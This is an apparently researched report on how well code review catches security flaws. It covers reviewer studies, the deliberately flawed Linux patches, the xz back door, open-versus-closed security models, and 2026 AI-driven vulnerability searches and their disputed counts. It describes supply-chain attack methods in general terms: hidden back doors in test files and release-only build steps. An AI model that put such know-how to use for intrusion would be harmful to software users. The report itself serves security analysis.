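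Paul and colleagues also tested which features of a review were associated with catching a flaw. The odds of catching one were about 24% lower for each extra directory a change touched. The odds were 4.55 times as high when the change was labelled as a bug fix, perhaps because the label made reviewers more careful, as the instruction did in the second experiment. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file did better, but those who had done many reviews overall did slightly worse. Paul and colleagues suggested that busy reviewers might be tired or hurried.

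The number of reviewers made no detectable difference to whether a flaw was caught. Each additional reviewer raised the odds by an estimated 4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.67). If reviewers were equally good and worked independently, adding a third to a group of two would raise the odds by at least 50%. Thompson and Wagner's study of 3,126 open-source projects, which *SeRe* also summarises, likewise found that the number of reviewers had little effect, although projects with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities.

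These results suggest that people who review the same change don't work independently. They don't prove that extra readers are useless, since developers may call in more reviewers for difficult changes, as Chromium's developers may have done.

### Flawed patches sent to Linux

A stricter test would be to send deliberately flawed changes to a real project without telling the reviewers. The reviewers would behave as they normally do, and the researchers would know exactly where each flaw was. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota did this to Linux in 2020. They submitted a few small patches under invented names. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities.

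Wu and Lu concluded that an attacker could get flaws into open-source software this way. They said they had taken care to keep the faulty patches out of the kernel. After the affair became public, the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board investigated and reported that maintainers had rejected or ignored every patch that was actually faulty.

By the board's account, the reviewers did well, but a handful of patches is too few to estimate a detection rate. Reviewers who catch only 70% of flawed patches would still catch four in a row about a quarter of the time. Reviewers may also read an unknown contributor's first patch more closely than a trusted colleague's. And a maintainer who ignores a patch keeps the flaw out without noticing it.

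Kernel developers objected that the researchers had experimented on them without their consent and wasted the time of overloaded people, many of them volunteers. The researchers had also risked putting flaws into software that runs on a vast number of machines. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects. Many developers found this hard to accept because the experiment tested how people would respond.

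In April 2021, after the same research group sent another set of dubious patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. The group said the new patches were honest and unconnected with the earlier experiment. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

Kernel developers then re-reviewed hundreds of earlier patches from people at the university. They judged most of them sound but found a few dozen that needed correcting. The faulty patches had already passed review, and nobody showed that the mistakes were deliberate. The second review probably caught more because the developers now had a reason to be suspicious.

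Researchers could run such tests more ethically by getting permission from a project's leaders, who would know which patches were flawed and could block them before release. Companies already test their own security in this way. Reviewers who had agreed in general to occasional tests might read more carefully for a while, so the results would be a little too favourable. But the project would learn which flaws its reviewers miss.

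### The xz back door

The most serious known test of this kind came from a real attacker, who targeted XZ Utils, an open-source file-compression package included in many Linux systems. Ayala and colleagues describe the attacker as a maintainer who had joined the project two years earlier. This person, or possibly a group, used the name Jia Tan, earned trust through ordinary contributions, and gained the right to publish releases.

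In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden back door. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ Utils, which allowed the back door to let the attacker run commands without a valid login. Code review offered no protection, because Jia Tan was one of the people in charge of the code and no independent reviewer had to approve the release.

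Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the back door about five weeks later. He was measuring the performance of a test system, not auditing XZ Utils, when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the compression library, worked out what it was doing, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions within days.

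Reading the public code would probably not have been enough to find the back door. The attacker had disguised the harmful program as compressed test files, which people can't read as source code. One instruction needed to activate it was in the release package but not in the public repository. Packagers at several Linux distributions had also adopted the new versions without noticing the back door.

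Open source mattered more once Freund was suspicious. He could see how the system fitted together, examine the scripts that built the library, and compare the release package with the repository. Other people could immediately check his findings and go through Jia Tan's earlier contributions. If the program had been closed, he could still have noticed the delay, and a skilled person can analyse a compiled program. But he might well have reported slow logins to the manufacturer and investigated no further.

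The discovery fits Raymond's longer wording better than his slogan. Freund was running an unfinished version of a Linux distribution, as beta-testers do, and he traced a symptom to its cause. Unlike most vulnerabilities, this one had a visible symptom, because the back door did extra work at every login, and Freund happened to measure performance for a living. If the attacker had written more efficient code, Freund would have had no reason to investigate, and the back door could have reached the stable versions of Linux that most servers run.

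## Is open-source software more secure than closed-source software?

Andres Freund could trace the xz back door quickly because he had the source code, but attackers can read the same code to look for flaws. In theory, access to the code may help attackers and defenders equally. Comparisons of real products show no consistent difference between open-source and closed-source software in how often people report flaws. Open-source developers may leave fewer known flaws unpatched, but attackers may exploit open-source flaws slightly sooner.

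### Why publishing the code might make no difference

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, publishing source code helps attackers and defenders equally. He developed the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005).

Anderson started from reliability growth models, which engineers use to predict how often software will fail after a given amount of testing. Testers find the most obvious flaws first. Suppose that testing exposes flaw i at an average rate of Eᵢ per hour. The chance that the flaw is still there after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt), and people come across the remaining flaws at a combined rate of

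E₁e^(−E₁t) + E₂e^(−E₂t) + … ≈ K/t

K is lower for code that was better to begin with. The approximation holds for large programs that have about as many flaws at each level of difficulty, for instance as many that take 1,000 to 10,000 hours to find as take 10,000 to 100,000 hours. For these programs, doubling the testing only halves the rate at which flaws turn up.

Suppose that nobody has the source code, and that this makes every flaw λ times as hard to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. In t hours of testing, defenders find only as many flaws as they would in t/λ hours with the source. They leave more flaws behind, which multiplies the rate by λ. But attackers also search λ times less effectively, which divides the rate by λ and brings it back to K/t.

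The table shows how long an attacker would need on average to find a flaw after 10,000 hours of testing, if K = 1 and λ = 5.

| Who has the source code | What the testing is worth, in hours with the source | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 2,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 50,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,000 | 2,000 hours |

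Anderson argued that a company selling closed software gets much less than the fivefold advantage in the third row of the table, even though its own staff have the source, because outsiders soon do far more testing than the staff. Suppose 50 employees test a program for 1,000 hours each, and 20,000 outsiders then try the compiled version for 50 hours each. With λ = 5, the employees' work equals 250,000 hours of outsider testing, while the outsiders themselves do a million hours. Attackers would need about 19% longer than if the program were open and had received the same hours of testing.

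This works better for crashes than for vulnerabilities, because people rarely trigger security flaws through ordinary use. If users' million hours reveal very few of these flaws, the company's own testers matter much more. But keeping the source closed also excludes any outsiders who would have searched it. Which effect is larger depends on how much scrutiny the open version would have attracted.

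Anderson's result still allows the choice between open and closed software to matter in practice. He compared the result to a theorem in economics, which says that under ideal conditions all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money. European governments still raised very different sums from selling mobile phone spectrum, because small differences in the rules mattered when conditions weren't ideal. His argument is similarly useful for working out which real conditions favour open or closed software.

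### Conditions that favour one side

The argument assumes that a program has many flaws, that they are independent of each other, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately.

Even if all this is true, attackers have an advantage when a program has a huge number of very obscure flaws. Anderson gives the extreme case of a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so has only a 0.1% chance of finding the one the attacker will use.

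Closing the code would help in this case. With λ = 5, the defender would find about 200 of the million flaws instead of 1,000, which makes little difference, but the attacker would need 5,000 hours instead of 1,000. Open and closed code are therefore equally secure only if testing removes a good share of the flaws that attackers are likely to find. Ozment and Schechter found that reports of flaws in old OpenBSD code fell over time, which suggests that this can happen, though slowly.

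Flaws are also often related, so finding one can lead people to others. For about 20 years, banks protected cash machine PINs with specialised processors that few people outside the payment industry paid attention to. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson says the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had protected these devices for a long time, but it had also left many similar flaws for people to find at once.

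The assumption that flaws are fixed immediately is the least realistic. IBM reportedly fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time they were reported. Anderson's team had long experience of security vendors who kept quiet about flaws and released a patch only when forced to, for example by television coverage. One vendor spent an entire grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame. Users of closed-source software can't fix such flaws themselves, although closed source doesn't cause the vendors' behaviour.

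Openness may also improve K, the starting quality of the code, if programmers take more care when they know others will read it. Anderson thought this plausible. He noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have been tested more. He suggested that better code or better testing had helped Linux compensate for having fewer users. This is weak evidence because it relies on the number of users as a measure of testing and on reported flaws as a measure of quality.

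### The case for openness, and for secrecy

*Increased security through open source* (Hoepman and Jacobs, 2008) made the case for openness by separating three things that people often call security. It used "security" for the number and severity of a system's vulnerabilities, "exposure" for the likelihood of a successful attack, and "risk" for that likelihood combined with the damage an attack would do. Publishing the source doesn't add flaws, so security stays the same on the day of publication, but exposure goes up because existing flaws become easier to see.

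They argued that both improve in the long run. Users of open-source software can hire their own experts to check the code, fix flaws without waiting for the vendor, remove parts they don't need, and recompile the program with extra safety checks. Users can also keep patching a product after its maker abandons it. With closed software, only the vendor can do most of this, but a determined attacker can still find flaws in the compiled program.

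Secrecy can also fail suddenly. Hoepman and Jacobs describe how parts of Microsoft's Windows NT source code leaked, and someone published an attack based on it within days. A leak puts a program in the bottom row of the earlier table, where attackers have the source but outside testers have never been able to use it. The leaked source code of some Diebold voting machines contained serious programming errors and vulnerabilities, which suggests that secrecy had also allowed careless work.

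Their conclusion depends on the period of increased exposure being short, but they don't measure it. Flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average, which makes a short period doubtful for many of them. Their conclusion also excludes devices whose software is hard to update, since finding a flaw does little good if nobody can install the fix.

Computer experts say that there is "no security through obscurity," while the military says that "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire argued that either can be right, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders.

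| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosing a security flaw helps defenders more when they can't be told about it privately or ordered to fix it. An army can tell its own soldiers about a weak point in a base and order them to repair it, so publishing the weakness would mainly help the enemy. The maker of a popular program can't reach all its users without attackers hearing too, and can't order users to install a patch.

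Swire also pointed out that secrecy works best against a first attack. Soldiers who walk into a hidden trap may not get a second chance, but someone attacking a mass-market program can buy a copy and try a million inputs at home. Each failed attempt takes almost no effort and may reveal something about the program. Secrecy should therefore protect a widely sold program less than a system that one organisation runs privately and monitors for intruders. Passwords and encryption keys should stay secret in either case.

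### Seventeen open and closed packages

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared eight open-source packages with nine closed-source ones that did similar jobs, including browsers, email programs, web servers, office software, operating systems and databases. He took the vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity to CVE entries, and searched vendors' websites and other sources for patches. The table shows the four types of software with one open-source and one closed-source package each. "Severe" means a CVSS score of 7 or more.

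| Package | Average days between disclosed flaws | Severe | No patch found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 (closed) | 13.3 | 46% | 66% |
| Firefox 2 (open) | 5.2 | 37% | 20% |
| Outlook Express 6 (closed) | 120.7 | 39% | 65% |
| Thunderbird 1 (open) | 13.8 | 47% | 5% |
| IIS 5 (closed) | 40.9 | 36% | 48% |
| Apache 2 (open) | 40.6 | 19% | 26% |
| Office 2003 (closed) | 19.2 | 68% | 4% |
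| OpenOffice 2 (open) | 63.2 | 63% | 21% |

Disclosure rates did not differ consistently between open-source and closed-source programs. People reported flaws more often in the open-source browser and email program, about equally often in the two web servers, and less often in the open-source office package. Schryen thought the rate depended mostly on factors other than whether the source was open, such as how attractive a program was to people looking for flaws. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, which covered both open and closed products, also suggests this.

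In 12 of the 17 packages, disclosed flaws accumulated at a steady rate. If people searched equally hard throughout, Anderson's K/t formula predicts a slowdown instead, with only as many flaws found between months 12 and 24 as between months 6 and 12. Either people searched harder as time went on, or they barely reduced the number of flaws left. The second explanation would weaken the equivalence argument, because attackers would gain from seeing the source code while defenders' fixes made little difference.

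The median severity was 5.7 for the open packages and 6.8 for the closed ones, and the median share of severe flaws was 30% for open packages and 46% for closed ones. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06), and Schryen concluded that open and closed software did not differ significantly. But with only eight packages in one group and nine in the other, a study is likely to detect a difference only if it is very large, around one and a half standard deviations, so his results do not rule out a moderate advantage for open source.

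The difference in patching was larger. The median share of disclosed flaws for which Schryen had found no patch by the end of February 2009 was 17.6% for open packages and 30.4% for closed ones. The closed packages varied far more, from 4% for Microsoft Office to 66% for Internet Explorer, while no open package exceeded about 26%. Schryen took this as a sign that open-source development might prevent extremely bad patching.

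However, six of the nine closed packages came from Microsoft, including the five with the worst patching records. Apple left only 7% of the flaws in Mac OS X unpatched and Oracle left 13% in its database, rates as good as those of most of the open packages. Microsoft also concentrated on patching severe flaws. In Internet Explorer, the median severity was 9.3 for patched flaws and 5.0 for unpatched ones. The comparison therefore reflects Microsoft's priorities before 2009 more than closed software in general, and Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy mattered most.

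He did not measure how fast vendors released patches, because the database's dates don't always match the day a flaw became public. Hoepman and Jacobs cite earlier evidence that open-source patches came out almost twice as fast. In a message to a security mailing list, Cran (2010) quoted a similar claim by the testing company Veracode that open-source teams fixed flaws faster than all other users of its service. Teams that use a testing service already take security seriously, so they may not be typical of open-source projects.

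### Attacks on flaws that are already public

After someone discloses a flaw, attackers race to exploit it before users install the patch. Source code could help them, because the fix for an open-source program usually shows exactly which lines were wrong, while attackers of a closed program have to compare the compiled versions from before and after the patch. Ransbotham (2016) suggested in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* that many readers may make open software safer before release, while access to the code makes flaws discovered afterwards more dangerous.

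Sam Ransbotham tested the second half of this idea in 2010 with two years of records from intrusion detection systems, which raise an alert when network traffic resembles a known attack. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he had 400 million alerts from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. He matched them to vulnerabilities in the national database and classified each affected product by hand as open or closed source.

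Attempts to exploit open-source flaws began about three days sooner than attempts to exploit closed-source flaws. LinuxInsider also reports that their overall penetration was roughly 50% higher, which suggests that they reached more of the clients. HITB's *open source could mean open door hackers* describes the same figure as a greater frequency of attacks, which wouldn't necessarily mean that more clients were attacked, since one client can receive thousands of attacks. The alerts recorded attempts, many of which may have failed.

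The security researcher Dave Aitel thought a better analysis would probably reverse the result. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010), he pointed out that one widely exploited bug in WordPress, an open-source program for running websites, could skew the whole study. Data on other projects also suggest that a few unusual ones could have a large effect on the average. A security company's analysis of 54 open-source projects, reported in Dark Reading's *Flaws Found in Some Open Source Projects Exploited More Often*, found published attack code for only 89 of 2,694 vulnerabilities (3.3%), but for at least one in ten in the most heavily targeted projects.

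Aitel's other main objection was that differences in how vendors release patches could distort the comparison. Microsoft bundles many fixes into one monthly release, and an attacker needs to exploit only one of the flaws to break into machines that haven't installed it. Open-source projects tend to release each fix when it is ready. If attackers exploited one of ten flaws that Microsoft fixed together, and three of ten that an open-source project fixed separately over several months, open-source flaws would look three times as likely to attract an attack, even if the source code had not helped attackers.

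The alerts also missed attacks on flaws that defenders didn't yet know about. If secrecy lets attackers use a flaw in closed software for longer before anyone notices, Ransbotham's comparison would leave out those attacks. The three-day difference is plausible for flaws that are already public, but it can't show which kind of software is attacked more overall.

### Fixes and searches that leave no public record

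A company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it in the next version without telling anyone. These silent fixes make a closed product's security record look better than it is. If a company's staff find 60 flaws and outsiders report 40, the public may learn of only the 40 that outsiders reported. Open-source developers also fix many flaws without requesting a CVE, as with most of the Linux bugs that syzkaller found, but outsiders can still count those fixes by looking through the commits.

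Silent fixes can also make a closed vendor look worse. Schryen counted a disclosed flaw as unpatched when he could find no information about a patch, so he would have counted a flaw as unpatched even if the vendor had fixed it without saying so. No vulnerabilities in Oracle's database became public for 202 days after its release, and then ten appeared on the same day. Schryen suspected that people had found them much earlier and that Oracle or the organisations that run the vulnerability catalogues had delayed publication.

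Outsiders also can't use a private repository to measure how long a flaw stayed in the code before it was fixed. Researchers could instead test old releases of a closed program to find the first one that contains the flaw, then count the time from that release to the patch. Doing the same for an open-source program would give a fairer comparison than looking at open-source code lifetimes alone, although it would still miss flaws that the company fixed without disclosing them.

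Closed products also receive outside scrutiny. Skilled searchers use disassemblers, which turn a compiled program into a list of basic machine instructions, and debuggers, which let them pause the program and inspect its memory. AI systems can now do part of this work. Anderson noted that compiled code is partly open to inspection in this way but may be hard to patch. λ may therefore be small for an expert searching for flaws, even though the lack of source code still makes it difficult for users to repair them.

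Products also differ in their value to attackers. Breaking into the most widely used operating system gives an attacker access to more machines, so Windows would attract more attacks than Linux on desktop computers even if the two were equally secure. The opposite may be true of web server software, where open-source programs are very common. Anderson suggested studying programs that had split into an open and a closed version, which would start with the same code and flaws. Researchers would still need to allow for differences in how many people used each version.

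Faster patching can also offset faster exploitation. If attackers start exploiting a public flaw three days sooner in an open-source program than in a closed one, its developers can make up for this by publishing a patch more than three days sooner, provided that users install both patches equally fast. However, developers often keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready. Patching faster then protects users from anyone who had already found the flaw, but it doesn't give them more time to update after the announcement. For the next few days, users of the open-source program may be in more danger, especially if they are slow to update.

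## What have AI systems found in code that people had already reviewed?

Comparisons of open and closed software count only reported flaws, so they don't show how many remain unreported. In 2026, several companies gave a better idea of that number by using AI systems to search thousands of open-source projects, including some that people had been reviewing for decades. The companies reported tens of thousands of possible flaws. Outsiders have checked only some of these, and maintainers have fixed few.

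### Old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that the company at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple search method. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and told the model, in effect, "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model could read the code, look for possible flaws, and run the program to test them. The researchers told each copy of the model to focus on a different file so that the copies wouldn't all find the same flaw. They began with the files the model had rated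 most likely to contain flaws, such as those that handle data from the internet. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

They ran this search about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious of several dozen findings was a flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine. Developers had added the faulty code in 1998, so it was there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it for another two decades. The crash required two mistakes, one of which was normally harmless by itself, so a reviewer could have noticed that one and reasonably let it pass.

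Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, the video software, cost about $10,000 and turned up a 16-year-old flaw. It began as a mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The flaw appears only when a video frame has far more sections than any normal video uses, so running the line was not enough to reveal it. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical and thought attackers would find it hard to exploit.

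The low cost of each run matters most for the many-eyes claim. If one reader in 1,000 would notice a flaw, a project needs 1,000 independent readers for a 63% chance of finding it, and few projects could gather that many attentive people. Anthropic paid less than $20 per run on average. But these runs weren't equivalent to 1,000 independent readers, because each focused on a different file and copies of one model probably share many blind spots.

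### Anthropic's count of possible flaws

Anthropic then searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table compares its figures from May and November. The May figures come from Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a dashboard quoted in a mailing-list message by Openwall (2026). The November figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

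| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that Anthropic knew were patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. If the same share of all the findings were real, there would be about 35,800 flaws. But Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the rest may be less reliable. The 6,009 also include flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 had no outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

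Some of the published findings are in projects that people had searched especially hard. One is a flaw in OpenSSL that the dashboard lists as critical, found after Heartbleed had prompted 12 years of extra funding, audits and fuzzing. The program uses memory after releasing it, a type of flaw that reviewers of Chromium OS missed far more often than they caught.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, checked an earlier version of Anthropic's public list of findings. He found that Anthropic had marked 202 findings as fixed and withdrawn 245. Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard at the time, which Garrity couldn't reconcile with the 202 fixes on the list. He also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

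Maintainers rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. The outside firms had agreed with Claude's exact rating 88% of the time. Anthropic says maintainers' ratings were lower because they often use severity rules specific to their project, which Claude doesn't have. A maintainer may know, for instance, that no attacker can reach a certain function.

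Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that something about the data seemed wrong to him because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic withholds the details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's text. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the hash, but until then outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is real.

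### NOVA's search of 3,915 projects

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a search system called NOVA that combines models from several developers. Zou (2026) reports in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* that NOVA found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. For each one, the system had to write a working demonstration of the flaw and repeat it in a clean copy of the program.

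| Language | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2.0 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Java and related languages | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| Ruby, Python and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |

Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that fewer than 100 of the projects produced over half of the findings (82 projects and 57%, according to the table). Most of the projects had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and small packages may never have had a careful outside reader. For those packages, NOVA's results mainly show what happens when nobody looks, and are weaker evidence of what skilled reviewers miss.

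Only 8% of the flaws were of types that fuzzers are good at exposing, such as memory errors. Many of the others came from code that lets users do things they shouldn't be allowed to, or that doesn't check input it should. These flaws rarely make a program crash, and reviewers of Chromium OS mostly missed flaws of these types too. AI searches may therefore add the kind of variety that Raymond thought a crowd of testers would provide.

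NOVA's results are harder to check than Anthropic's. Help Net Security notes that Unit 42 had not named any affected project, published a CVE identifier or said when it reported the flaws. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against unpatched flaws, and Zou's article advertises it. NOVA's total of 14,090 flaws may include 4,141 cases in which one program was exposed to a flaw in another that it relied on. If it includes all of them, the number of separate flaws is closer to 10,000.

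### The dispute over a FreeBSD flaw

Carlini and colleagues preferred to test models on unknown flaws because a model may remember a known one from its training data. That reasoning is relevant to one of Anthropic's best-known examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. FreeBSD's developers fixed the flaw in March 2026 and credited Nicholas Carlini "using Claude". When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 12 days later, it said that this model had found the flaw.

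The blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (flyingpenguin, 2026) questioned whether Mythos Preview deserved the credit. After Carlini wrote to confirm that it did, the revised post still objected that cheap models could also find the flaw and that an older Claude model could exploit it. The post also claimed that FreeBSD shared the faulty code with software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT had fixed its copy in 2007, and FreeBSD adopted the code the next year without the fix. The post argued that the model had seen the 2007 fix in training and merely retrieved it.

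Nobody outside Anthropic can easily test that explanation. But if the history is right, people had found this flaw long ago and the fix never reached everyone who used the code, much as happened with some of the flaws that OpenBSD's developers fixed. FreeBSD's users were equally exposed, and the model was useful to them, whether it found the flaw by reasoning or reproduced it from training data.

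Other companies questioned whether finding the flaw required such an advanced model. AISLE, a company with a competing search system, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight small models it tested detected the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (pieces of text). But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code for them.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, reported a harder test in *Needles and haystacks*. According to a forum post, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Semgrep gave existing models the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw. When Semgrep pointed to the exact function, the models came closer but still needed a precise description of how the flaw worked to find it reliably.

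clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes a test between these extremes, in which two small models searched about 50 FreeBSD files with AISLE's published method. They could find the flaw, but buried it among false alarms. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos* made a similar complaint about AISLE's own test, counting 12 false alarms in 18 chances. At that rate, a search of 1,000 functions with one vulnerability among them would flag about 666 sound functions along with the faulty one.

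People who called Heartbleed obvious already knew which lines to look at, and AISLE's models had similar help. Choosing where to look and rejecting false alarms are a large part of a real search, so AISLE's result doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaw unaided. It does suggest that attackers don't need the best model once they know roughly where a flaw is.

### Estimating the flaws that remain

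None of these totals shows how many flaws are still in the code, but the overlap between independent searchers can give a rough estimate. Suppose that one searcher finds 200 flaws in a program, another finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The second searcher found 30 of the first one's 200, or 15%. If that searcher finds 15% of all flaws, the 150 must be 15% of the total, which is therefore about 1,000. In general,

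N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here N is the estimated total number of flaws, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each searcher found, and m is the number both found. In the example, the two searchers have together found 320 different flaws (200 + 150 − 30), leaving about 680 that neither has found.

The estimate is too low if the searchers tend to miss the same flaws. If the program contains another 1,000 flaws that neither can recognise, their lists stay the same and the formula still gives 1,000, although the true total is 2,000. The estimate is too high if the searchers specialise in different things. Two searchers who divide the files between them would have no flaws in common, and the formula would give an infinite total.

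Unit 42 published enough data to attempt to estimate the total number of flaws in 14 projects that it searched with several models separately. The most productive model found 235 flaws, and the least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. The two models therefore had at most 46 flaws in common. With an overlap of 46, the formula gives 235 × 139 / 46, or about 710 flaws in total, and a smaller overlap would give more. By this estimate, the most productive model found at most a third of the flaws.

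Different models may be good at finding different types of flaw, which would make the estimate of 710 too high. They also learn from much of the same public text and code, so they may miss the same flaws, which would make it too low. Still, the small overlap is a good reason to doubt that one AI search, even a very productive one, finds most of the flaws in a program.

Comparing Anthropic's findings with NOVA's in the same projects would give a better estimate, since different teams built the two systems. The companies could do this privately without revealing unpatched flaws. Outsiders can't, because NOVA's projects are unnamed and most of Anthropic's findings are still public only as hashes.

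### Few matches for NOVA, many duplicates in Linux

Only 85 of NOVA's 14,090 findings, or 0.6%, matched vulnerabilities in public sources. The figure is low largely because developers usually fix a flaw before or soon after it becomes public, so a search of current code won't find most of the flaws that people reported in earlier years. The low match rate therefore doesn't show that people had found almost none of the flaws in these projects.

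The 85 matches are more useful as a measure of rediscovery, which is how often someone else independently finds the same flaw. Most of these flaws became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. Zou took this as a sign that many organisations were running similar searches, and thought it reasonable to assume that attackers were too.

Two studies from 2017 had estimated how often rediscovery happens. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, including many in popular browsers, and concluded that at least two parties independently discover 15–20% of vulnerabilities within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of about 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year.

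If NOVA found its flaws evenly over two months and Unit 42 checked for matches at the end, the average flaw had about one month in which someone else could find and publish it. In that time, others would have rediscovered about 0.5% of the flaws at RAND's rate, or 1.3–1.8% at the higher rates. NOVA's 0.6% is close to RAND's figure, but the true rate was probably higher, because people who report a flaw often keep it secret for up to 90 days while the developers prepare a patch.

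Linus Torvalds had the opposite experience. In May 2026 he wrote that AI reports had made the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable, with enormous duplication", because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools (Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026)). Many people search Linux, while few others may have examined the thousands of projects that NOVA searched. Torvalds also sees private reports as they arrive, whereas Unit 42 could count only flaws that had become public. These duplicates don't prove Linux is nearly free of flaws, because people who use the same tools also miss the same flaws.

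Finding flaws also helps defenders more when attackers are likely to rediscover them, because each patch then removes a flaw that an attacker might soon have used. If the code contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, patching thousands may leave attackers with plenty of others, as in Anderson's example of a million obscure flaws. Duplicate reports waste maintainers' time, but they also suggest that fixing the reported flaws would protect users.

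### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws to maintainers and learned of 532 more patches. The number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some of the unchecked reports are wrong and Anthropic doesn't always hear about a fix. But some maintainers had already asked the company in the spring to slow down.

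Checking reports takes time even when nothing needs fixing. GitHub's security staff received so many weak reports that they began to require a working demonstration of each flaw and proof that it matters. Torvalds asked people who find a bug with AI to write a patch as well. A large community doesn't necessarily make the work easier. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the code changes they received were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects.

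The quality of vulnerability reports can change quickly, as it did for curl, the data-transfer tool. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in 2025 that worthless AI reports were overwhelming the project, and curl later stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports. By April 2026, he said that the worthless reports had stopped and that curl was getting more and more "really good security reports", almost all written with AI help. The better reports still took time to handle.

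Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed, but Stenberg's team judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity, and Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing", according to AISLE. AISLE also reports that curl's developers had rewritten each line about four times on average. The search may have found little because careful maintenance had left few flaws, or because people using other AI tools had already found most of them.

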